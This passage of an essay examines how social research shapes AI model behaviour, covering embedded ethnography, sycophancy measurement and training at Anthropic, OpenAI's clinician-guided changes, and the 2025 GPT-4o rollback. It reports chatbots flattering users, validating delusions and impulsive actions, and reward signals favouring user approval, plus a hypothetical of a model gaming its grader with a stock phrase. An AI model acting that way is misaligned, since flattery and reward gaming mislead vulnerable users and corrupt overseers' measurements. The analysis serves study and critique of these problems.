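The menus had a similar limit. The team cited a study of 21 medical conversations in which doctors asked 91% of the questions, and built the program partly to let patients ask more. Patients could ask the computer as many questions as they liked, but only ones the builders had prepared. These came from real patients, which was a clear improvement on guessing, but anyone with a different question still had to raise it in a consultation, where patients asked few questions.

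The builders left the consultation as it was because they thought getting American doctors to spend more time talking to patients was not a viable option. They wrote that they were not trying to change how health-care providers behaved. A program that depended on doctors behaving differently might never have reached a clinic. Forsythe's fieldwork could therefore change what the computer told patients, but not the decision to respond to an unequal conversation between doctor and patient by building a computer program.

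As ethnography gained a reputation for being useful, computer scientists and doctors began doing it themselves. The project contributed to this trend, which Forsythe came to distrust. Her posthumous article *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* (1999) described six misconceptions about fieldwork that she had met among scientists, including the one in the title. Another was that to learn what people do, one need only ask them, which is roughly the mistake the knowledge engineers had made. She thought that untrained fieldworkers overlooked much of what anthropologists consider essential and produced superficial, unreliable results.

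### Four questions at the bench

Erik Fisher wanted to raise social questions while scientists could still act on the answers. He first tried this as a self-described "embedded humanist" in the engineer Roop Mahajan's nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. Fisher, Mahajan and the philosopher Carl Mitcham set out the idea in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006). "Midstream" is the period between the decision to fund a project and the finished product, when researchers make hundreds of small choices that hardly anyone outside the laboratory sees.

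At Arizona State University, Fisher turned the method into a program called socio-technical integration research, or STIR. With a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), it placed doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in 20 laboratories in ten countries. Each stay lasted about twelve weeks. The visitor met regularly with individual scientists and went through the same four questions about whatever they were doing at the time:

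1. What is being decided?
2. What bears on the decision?
3. What else could be done?
4. What might follow from each choice?

Suppose a doctoral student is about to order a solvent. She may not think of this as a decision, because the laboratory has always used that one. When a visiting social scientist asks what bears on the choice, she mentions price and purity. When asked about alternatives, she remembers a less toxic solvent that a colleague once tried, and another question leads her to think about who handles the waste. The social scientist hasn't told her what to do or claimed to know any chemistry. They go through the questions again a week later, and by then she may have tested the other solvent.

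Most of the changes Fisher and his colleagues reported were of this size. Scientists switched to a different catalyst or other material, adopted safer ways of handling and disposing of materials, or altered the design of an experiment. Some of the changes also helped the research, which made the visits easier to justify to the head of a laboratory. Daan Schuurbiers, who used the method in laboratories in the Netherlands and Arizona, distinguished two kinds of reflection in *What happens in the Lab* (2011): looking for better ways to reach existing aims, and questioning those aims and the assumptions behind them. STIR can prompt both, but a change such as a new catalyst is evidence only of the first.

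Mahajan co-authored the 2006 article, which shows that at least one host thought the exercise worthwhile. But laboratories could refuse to take part, and those that agreed were presumably more open to such questions than most.

The evidence that STIR works is suggestive at best. Laboratories change their materials and procedures all the time, and without similar laboratories that had no visitor, nobody can say how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The person who asked the questions usually also recorded the results and was writing a dissertation about them. The best evidence comes from individual cases in which a scientist first mentions an alternative in answer to a question and adopts it soon afterwards. It would be easy enough to design a stronger test. Fisher could have recruited forty laboratories, randomly chosen twenty to receive a visitor first, and had someone who didn't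 know which laboratories had been chosen count the changes in all of them.

Related methods have since reached AI research. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2025), by Theresa Willem and colleagues, describes tools for ethicists and social scientists who join teams developing AI for health care. The tools include observing the team, interviewing its members and the people its system will affect, and analyzing the system for bias. These embedded researchers can use more methods than a STIR visitor and stay with a project longer. However, Willem and colleagues drew on their experience in research projects and did not compare teams with and without an embedded researcher. The teams they worked with were also not under pressure to release a product to millions of users, so their experience may not carry over to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

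### Human practices at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, gave social scientists a much grander position. It opened in 2006 with about $16 million from the NSF and brought together laboratories at several universities, including Berkeley, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, directed it. Three of its divisions worked on biological parts, on devices made from them, and on the cells that would house them. Rabinow, at Berkeley, and Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, led the fourth division, Human Practices.

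The engineers and the NSF wanted this division to deal with problems they could already foresee. Someone might use synthetic biology to make a weapon, or an engineered organism might escape. There were disputes about who could own a piece of DNA, and the public might turn against the whole field, as many Europeans had against genetically modified crops. The obvious model was the Human Genome Project, which had paid scholars to study the ethical, legal and social implications of its research. Those scholars worked alongside the scientists but had little say in the research.

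Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett thought that this arrangement brought ethics in too late. They wanted collaboration, in which people from different fields work out together what the problem is, rather than cooperation, in which each specialist does a separate, already defined task. They also wanted the center to judge its research by whether it contributed to "flourishing", meaning a good life in a fuller sense than health, safety or wealth. On security, they argued that rules and technical safeguards could not anticipate every misuse, so the center should also prepare for unforeseen events.

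The engineers had a different job in mind. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and Bennett describe an experiment that, in their view, SynBERC rejected. By their account, the engineers were mostly friendly but indifferent. The anthropologists had to learn a good deal of biology to take part in meetings, while the biologists felt no need to learn anthropology, and an engineer could build a career at SynBERC without thinking about Human Practices at all.

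The NSF reviewed the center regularly, and its reviewers wanted results they could recognize. Rabinow lost leadership of the division around 2010, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer and one of the founders of synthetic biology, took over.

This is easy to understand from the funder's side. The NSF sets up engineering research centers to produce usable technology, and every division has to show what it has delivered. A division responsible for safety and security had produced a demanding set of concepts, but an engineer who accepted all of them might still not have known what to do differently. Rabinow answered that the reviewers and engineers wanted somebody to manage risks and reassure the public, and would not consider changing their own habits. Both explanations could be true. The fullest account comes from the two men whose approach lost, so most of what is known about the engineers' reasons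 comes from people who disagreed with them.

Rabinow formally ranked equal to the engineers who led SynBERC's other divisions, but this helped him surprisingly little. He had no authority over their experiments, and they did not need his work to do their own. His division was heard, at least at the center's meetings, but there is no well-documented case of SynBERC stopping or redesigning an experiment because of Human Practices.

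### Why some placements changed practice

Forsythe's fieldwork and the STIR visits both produced identifiable changes, but Rabinow's placement apparently did not. The length of the stay doesn't explain the difference, since STIR visitors stayed only twelve weeks and Rabinow had about four years.

A better explanation is that Forsythe and the STIR visitors worked close to a specific decision that had not yet been made. The Pittsburgh team had not yet built its tutoring program when the interviews showed that patients didn't need one. A STIR visitor was talking to the person who would order the solvent. In both cases someone on the technical side could act on the finding without asking permission. Rabinow wanted a whole center to reconsider its purpose, which no single engineer could have done even if persuaded.

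The hosts also accepted the purpose of the successful placements. Buchanan wanted a program that patients would use, and laboratory heads did not object to safer chemicals. SynBERC provides the best comparison, because Oye and Rabinow worked in the same division under the same director and funder. Oye concentrated on regulation, safety and intellectual property, which the engineers already regarded as problems, and he kept his place in the center after Rabinow lost the leadership. A single comparison can't rule out personality or luck as the reason for their different outcomes.

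Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist, took part in both STIR and Human Practices and compared them in his dissertation, *Flourishing and Discordance* (2012). STIR ran more smoothly, but he was dissatisfied with it because the visitor's role was to help scientists reflect on their own decisions, which left little room for an anthropologist's own inquiry. His objection resembles Forsythe's criticism of the migraine program. Both placements let a social scientist influence how a laboratory pursued its goal but gave them little chance to argue that the goal was wrong. There is no documented case in any of the three placements of a social scientist stopping or redirecting a decision, the highest level of influence.

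## How does social research change the way an AI model behaves?

The Pittsburgh team could type a reassuring paragraph about brain tumors directly into its migraine program, but staff at an AI developer have to turn a researcher's observation into something they can count, and then into training material. Each step leaves out some of what the researcher saw.

### From an observation to a definition

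In an invented example, a researcher reads conversations in which people tell a chatbot about quarrels, and notices that the model tends to take the user's side. One woman writes that her sister skipped their mother's birthday to punish her, and the model replies that the sister is manipulative. The researcher writes three pages about the pattern, noting that the model sides with users more readily the more upset they are. She also suspects that some users are rehearsing an angry message they are about to send, while others hope the chatbot will talk them out of sending one.

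Engineers can't train a model on three pages of observations, so the team needs a definition. Suppose it decides that a model sides too readily with a user if it says or implies that the other person was in the wrong when it has only the user's account. Two people applying this definition to the same conversation would usually reach the same answer. But the definition ignores why the user was writing, so it loses the distinction between users who were rehearsing a message and users who hoped to be stopped. It would also classify a model as siding too readily with a user if it told a woman that her husband was wrong to hit her.

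### Two coders and 200 conversations

Next the team needs a labeled sample. In the same invented example, two coders separately read 200 conversations and mark each one "yes" if the model sided too readily with the user and "no" if it didn't.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 50 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 20 | 120 |

The coders agreed on 170 of the 200 conversations, or 85%, but they would have agreed on many of these by chance. The first coder said yes to 60 conversations (30%) and the second to 70 (35%). If each had given the same number of yeses at random, both would have said yes to about 10.5% of the conversations (0.30 × 0.35) and both would have said no to 45.5% (0.70 × 0.65). So chance alone would produce 56% agreement.

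Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44 ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers would usually accept 0.66 for a judgment of this kind, though the cutoffs are conventions. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the behavior is rare. If the coders had both said yes to only 2 conversations and both said no to 168, with the same 30 disagreements, they would have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would be about 0.04.

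Kappa doesn't measure whether the coders are right, since two people with the same blind spot will agree very well. The 30 disagreements also deserve more attention than they usually get. Perhaps the model told a user "that sounds hurtful", which one coder took as sympathy and the other as a verdict on the sister. Coders normally discuss such cases and settle on one label, so the data doesn't record why they disagreed. There is also no single correct rate. One coder found that the model sided too readily with the user in 30% of conversations and the other found 35%, so a later drop from 35% to 30% could come from changing coders.

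### From labels to training

The team then builds a test set, a fixed collection of conversations that stop just before the model's reply. It can run every new model on this set and have another model code the replies, after checking the coding model's labels against the human ones. This makes the measurement easy to repeat. But the conversations stay the same while real users change what they ask, and a test that scores one reply can't show a model gradually giving in to a user over an hour.

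The next step is to write a line in the behavior specification, perhaps "When you have heard only one side of a conflict, do not declare the other person at fault." OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so one line there can affect the work of several teams. The line also has to work alongside others about showing empathy and respecting users' choices. The 200 conversations had shown how these aims conflict, which is more than a single sentence can convey.

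Staff need examples to train the model. TechInformed reported that Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. In the invented case, the model would answer thousands of made-up quarrels, and a grader would give higher scores to answers that fit the new line. The model could score well by adding "I've only heard your side" to every reply, including the one to the woman whose husband hit her.

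Finally, the team repeats the test. Suppose the rate has fallen from 30% to 12%. That would be a real change in what the team defined, but the test can't detect anything the definition left out, such as whether the woman sent her sister the message.

### Advice about relationships

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a real case that followed most of this route. The researchers took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. The researchers excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

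The researchers were looking for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of being frank with them, which became notorious in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. A classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The researchers chose to work on relationships because that topic was much more common than spirituality. Going by the published percentages, relationship conversations accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

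The researchers thought Claude was more sycophantic about relationships partly because users pushed back more often, in 21% of those conversations against an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, the extra six points would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. The rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate, so most of the gap must have another cause. The researchers also mention that Claude hears only one side of the story, which seems a better explanation.

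The researchers collected the ways in which users had pressed Claude, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built synthetic training scenarios from them. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave it the conversation so far, with the earlier model's replies presented as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so this made it harder for the new model to respond differently.

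The new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in the other domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

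This is the best-documented case of the middle level of influence at an AI developer, because Anthropic names the finding, the training data built from it and the change in a repeated test. But the test only compares behavior before and after, and many other things changed between the two models, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much the new data contributed. They could have found out by training a second Opus 4.7 without the relationship scenarios, though that would have been expensive. Claude also graded the answers during training, and another Claude model scored the test conversations, with staff checking only a small subset by hand. If Claude has a mistaken idea of frankness, it would affect both the training and the test.

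Several of the researchers belong to the Societal Impacts team. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) profiled the team five months earlier, when it had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Most of them wanted Anthropic to use their research more to improve its models and products. One of their clearest successes until then had been in monitoring. Using Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, they found a network of bots that Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed and that was using Claude's free version to produce spam. The company then improved its detection of coordinated misuse, but this did not change how Claude answered users.

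### Clinicians and users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work for a similar purpose with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses and commented on OpenAI's approach. They worked on the same steps an embedded psychologist would, but as outside advisers.

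OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad responses in three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which a user seems to rely on ChatGPT emotionally at the expense of other people. It also edited the Model Spec to make explicit, for example, that the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the updated model went live on October 3.

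| Conversation | Responses that met the guidelines in automated tests | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in responses short of the guidelines in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% before, 92% after | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 77% before, 91% after | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% before, 97% after | 42% | about 80% |

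The three measures have different weaknesses. The automated tests compare the update with the previous version of GPT-5, which is the right comparison, but OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to score it. The clinicians could judge the responses independently, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings include every other improvement OpenAI had made since. The estimates for real use come closest to measuring what matters, but they are the hardest to get right. OpenAI put the share of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. Suppose a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 63 of the 70 people with signs and about 1,000 people without.

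The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. OpenAI doesn't give a kappa, which would correct for agreement by chance. If the clinicians rejected half of all responses, 74% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.48, but if they rejected only a fifth, it would be about 0.19. Somebody at OpenAI still had to decide what the model should do in the roughly one-quarter of cases where experienced professionals disagreed.

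There is good evidence here that ChatGPT's behavior changed, but weaker evidence of how much the clinicians contributed. They confirmed the areas OpenAI had chosen to work on, and OpenAI doesn't mention them overturning any of its assumptions, whereas Buchanan's team could point to a tutoring program it had abandoned. Still, the clinicians probably made some difference, since they wrote ideal answers and rated real ones. This kind of rating can also miss some risks. OpenAI has since described danger that becomes clear only over time, from signals spread across many messages, as a difficult long-term problem.

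### Rules from the public

Social researchers can also ask the public what should be in the behavior specification. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose co-founder, Saffron Huang, later joined the Societal Impacts team. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything outside the model's control. The statements removed included a demand that AI report illegal activity.

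The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would score 0.77. If support in the second group fell to 50%, the score would be 0.45, even though most people overall might still agree. They set the cutoff at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

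The researchers reworded each of the participants' statements as an instruction to fit Anthropic's training method. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They kept the changes small, but this one turns a standard into a comparison, and the more respectful of two responses may still be rude. Participants also hadn't said which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the researchers left that to the model.

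Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. This comparison, which the later work on relationship advice lacked, allows a much stronger conclusion about cause. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability, and it did as well as the other model in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined political questions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

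The experiment has limits. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they trained each again. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and both were research models. For its product, Field reports that Anthropic compared the public's views with its own constitution and made some changes. With its Claude 3 models, Anthropic said it had used this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights. The experiment compared whole constitutions, so it can't show what effect that one principle had on Claude.

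For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to judge examples instead of writing rules. Each person ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects participants' views, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model could have matched participants' rankings by predicting what people like, regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

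Staff turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. A reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. A researcher also read the participants' responses and wrote proposals, which was slower but caught things the automated method missed. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

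OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI adopted a change about political content for a broad audience, but not proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that participants had judged single responses and had not considered risks such as mass political manipulation. This is reasonable, but it means the public could change the specification only where OpenAI was willing to change it. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI announced the edits without a test of whether they changed how ChatGPT behaved, so only the change to the specification is documented.

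### Interviewing by machine

In March 2026 Anthropic published a far larger study, which has had much less visible effect on Claude's behavior. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, held within a week in December 2025. A version of Claude that Anthropic had tested on 1,250 professionals conducted the interviews. Each interview covered the same main questions, including what users would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

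The follow-up questions are an advantage over a questionnaire. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned their families only when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. No human team could have held so many conversations in so many languages in a week. Some people may also be more open with a machine. One graduate student had begun telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner. But Anthropic didn't compare its interviewer with human ones, so the effect on candor is unknown.

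The method misses much of what an ethnographer could learn. Like Forsythe's knowledge engineers, the interviewer learns only what people tell it. If a man's wife left the room while he described how much time AI had saved him, for example, the interviewer couldn't notice. It also kept to its main questions throughout, whatever the early answers suggested.

Claude conducted these interviews about AI, so it was also part of their subject. A respondent in South Korea described confiding in Claude during a difficult time with a friend, and then losing the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the respondent said. A human interviewer might have heard the same story, but would not have been the one accused. Other respondents may have spoken more kindly about AI to Claude than they would have to a human interviewer.

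Claude then sorted the answers and helped to pick out quotations, and the choice of categories made a large difference to the numbers. Emotional support comes to 6% if each person's experience goes into one main category, and 16% if the count covers everyone who discussed it as a benefit anywhere in the interview, including a few who only expected it. Both figures are correct, but a manager who saw only the 6% might well give emotional support less attention.

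The study may also overstate how positive people are about AI. Two-thirds of respondents were positive, but they were all active Claude users, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. In a separate Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The two studies asked different questions, but the survey suggests that a study of active users can miss many of the public's concerns.

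Anthropic says that its interviews with 81,000 people inform how it builds Claude, "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing", and suggested further research. It doesn't name a change to Claude that came from them. About 11% of respondents worried that AI was too agreeable, and Anthropic's work on relationship advice appeared six weeks later, but Anthropic bases that work on its analysis of conversations and doesn't credit the interviews. The relationship study supports the general promise on Anthropic's Societal Impacts page to act on what it learns better than the interviews do.

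### Helping workers or replacing them

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Economists call such steering directed technical change. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said (*Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). He also wants to help the company understand where its commercial interests conflict with the public benefit.

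McCrory acknowledged that this was a question rather than a result, so there is no change to assess yet. The first difficulty is defining what counts as helping a worker and what counts as displacing one. The economist Jason Furman, who moderated the event, asked which term would apply to a model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that it would do both, helping Furman and displacing the assistant. To train Claude to favor one over the other, a team would need conversations that coders could label as helping or displacing. But Furman's conversations would show a professor getting help with his research, and the assistant wouldn't appear in them.

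## Why do qualitative warnings lose to launch metrics?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of the staff who had tried it said it felt wrong. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The testers had only the judgment they had formed by talking to the model, whereas the Anthropic researchers who later worked on Claude's relationship advice had a count and a repeatable test to support their case. The testers' judgment was much the same kind of evidence as an ethnographer's early notes, though OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers and doesn't mention any social scientists among them.

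### An update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the sycophantic update. Several reward signals score the model's responses, for example on whether they are correct, follow the Model Spec or please users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

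As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a release. Staff ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, staff gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared these users' ratings and usage with those of people who still had the old one.

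*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The return rate had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

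The Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The warning was weaker according to OpenAI, which says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, though some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its formal feedback. The wording matters because avoiding sycophancy was already in the Model Spec, whereas a manager who hears only that a model feels off has to guess how much of the complaint is personal taste.

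The testers were heard, which is the lowest level of influence, but they couldn't point to a sycophancy score because OpenAI's release process had no such test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results on subjective impressions alone, and it launched the update because trial users liked the model. The company writes that "we" decided, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't name the person responsible either.

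OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described the model as "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

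Users still had a sycophantic model after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, which may be true compared with HH. The company's leaders knew about the problem by then, so a missed warning can't explain why they chose the March version.

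Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, but the reporters describe trouble throughout the spring and summer, so it can't have caused most of these crises. The cases also can't show how many crises would have occurred with a blunter chatbot.

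OpenAI also had research that should have made it suspicious of the return rate. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Whether heavy use caused their troubles or resulted from them, some of an increase in daily visits might come from people who were doing badly. OpenAI admitted that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

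### How an average hides concentrated harm

Even an accurate average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose users rate a chatbot out of 100. An update that makes it slightly better for almost everyone but much worse for one person in a thousand can still raise the average rating.

| Users | Share | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 99.9% | 80 | 81 |
| Harmed users | 0.1% | 80 | 30 |
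| Average | 100% | 80 | about 80.9 |

The new average is 0.999 × 81 + 0.001 × 30 = 80.949. The harmed users lower it by only about 0.05, from 81, and a manager who sees the average will conclude that the update is an improvement. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.1% of them would be 1.2 million people.

The harmed group could be much larger without lowering the average. Each harmed user loses 50 points and every other user gains one, so the average falls only if more than one user in 51 is harmed. That is almost 2% of users, or over 23 million people.

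Staff could look at the lowest ratings instead of the average, but this works poorly in a small trial. Suppose 1% of users rate any version very low, and the new version harms another 0.1%, who also rate it very low. With 10,000 people on each version, the old one would get about 100 very low ratings and the new one about 110, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a million people on each version, the figures would be about 10,000 and 11,000, a difference that chance would almost never produce, but the trial would have harmed about a thousand people by then.

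The example also assumes that harmed users give low ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Someone who believed such a claim might rate the chatbot 95 and return every day, and his rating would raise the average even though the chatbot was harming him. A larger trial wouldn't fix this. Somebody would have to read the conversations or ask the users again a few months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

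### Have the new release rules held?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behavior, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or indirect and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish known limitations with its smaller updates.

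OpenAI did begin to measure sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on the benchmark results site Wizwand, lists a preliminary test of GPT-5 in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

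The release process now also covers emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes tests of the model in long conversations with simulated users on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and online trials showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity cases, including those where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

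The evidence that a behavior problem can now block a launch is much weaker. The sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant card on safety, health and bias contain no separate score for sycophancy, and a model could pass a test of emotional reliance while still praising terrible business plans. The card also records statistically significant declines in the share of responses within OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult prompts, from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content. OpenAI released the model with an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content and further protections for users it believed to be under 18. These safeguards may well be adequate, but if OpenAI will launch despite a measured decline, a tester who can offer only an impression will probably still struggle to persuade it to delay.

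OpenAI has kept its promise about known limitations inconsistently. In June 2025 it warned in its release notes that an update to ChatGPT's voice could reduce audio quality and produce unintended sounds. But in its notes for five updates to the tone or style of its Instant models between January and May 2026, it listed no known limitations in the models' behavior. One of these updates, on March 16, reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier. Such phrases encourage people to keep chatting, and the Model Behavior team had complained that HH did the same. Either the testers missed the phrases or somebody decided they weren't serious enough to delay the release.

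Release documents can't show whether a tester's unease has ever stopped a launch, because a model that OpenAI decided not to release would have no release document. In the clearest later reversal, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 after automated monitoring measured an increase in flagged content. The pressure to grow also continued. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

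### Evidence from other companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who work on responsible AI or build AI systems. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Staff described having time for only superficial tests of bias. They also met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch.

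This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the researchers used similar methods. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work and questions them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. A person whose advice was rejected may not know why, and is unlikely to tell an interviewer that the advice was poor. To find out why it was rejected, a researcher would need to watch the managers make the decision and also talk to them.

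Most of the studies examined older predictive systems, not generative AI, so their findings may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Deng and colleagues call for ethnographic and other long-term research, and for studies of the leading AI labs. They also found that, since 2023, researchers have described more specialized jobs, more routine fairness testing and firmer internal policies, so the literature doesn't support the view that companies simply ignore this work.

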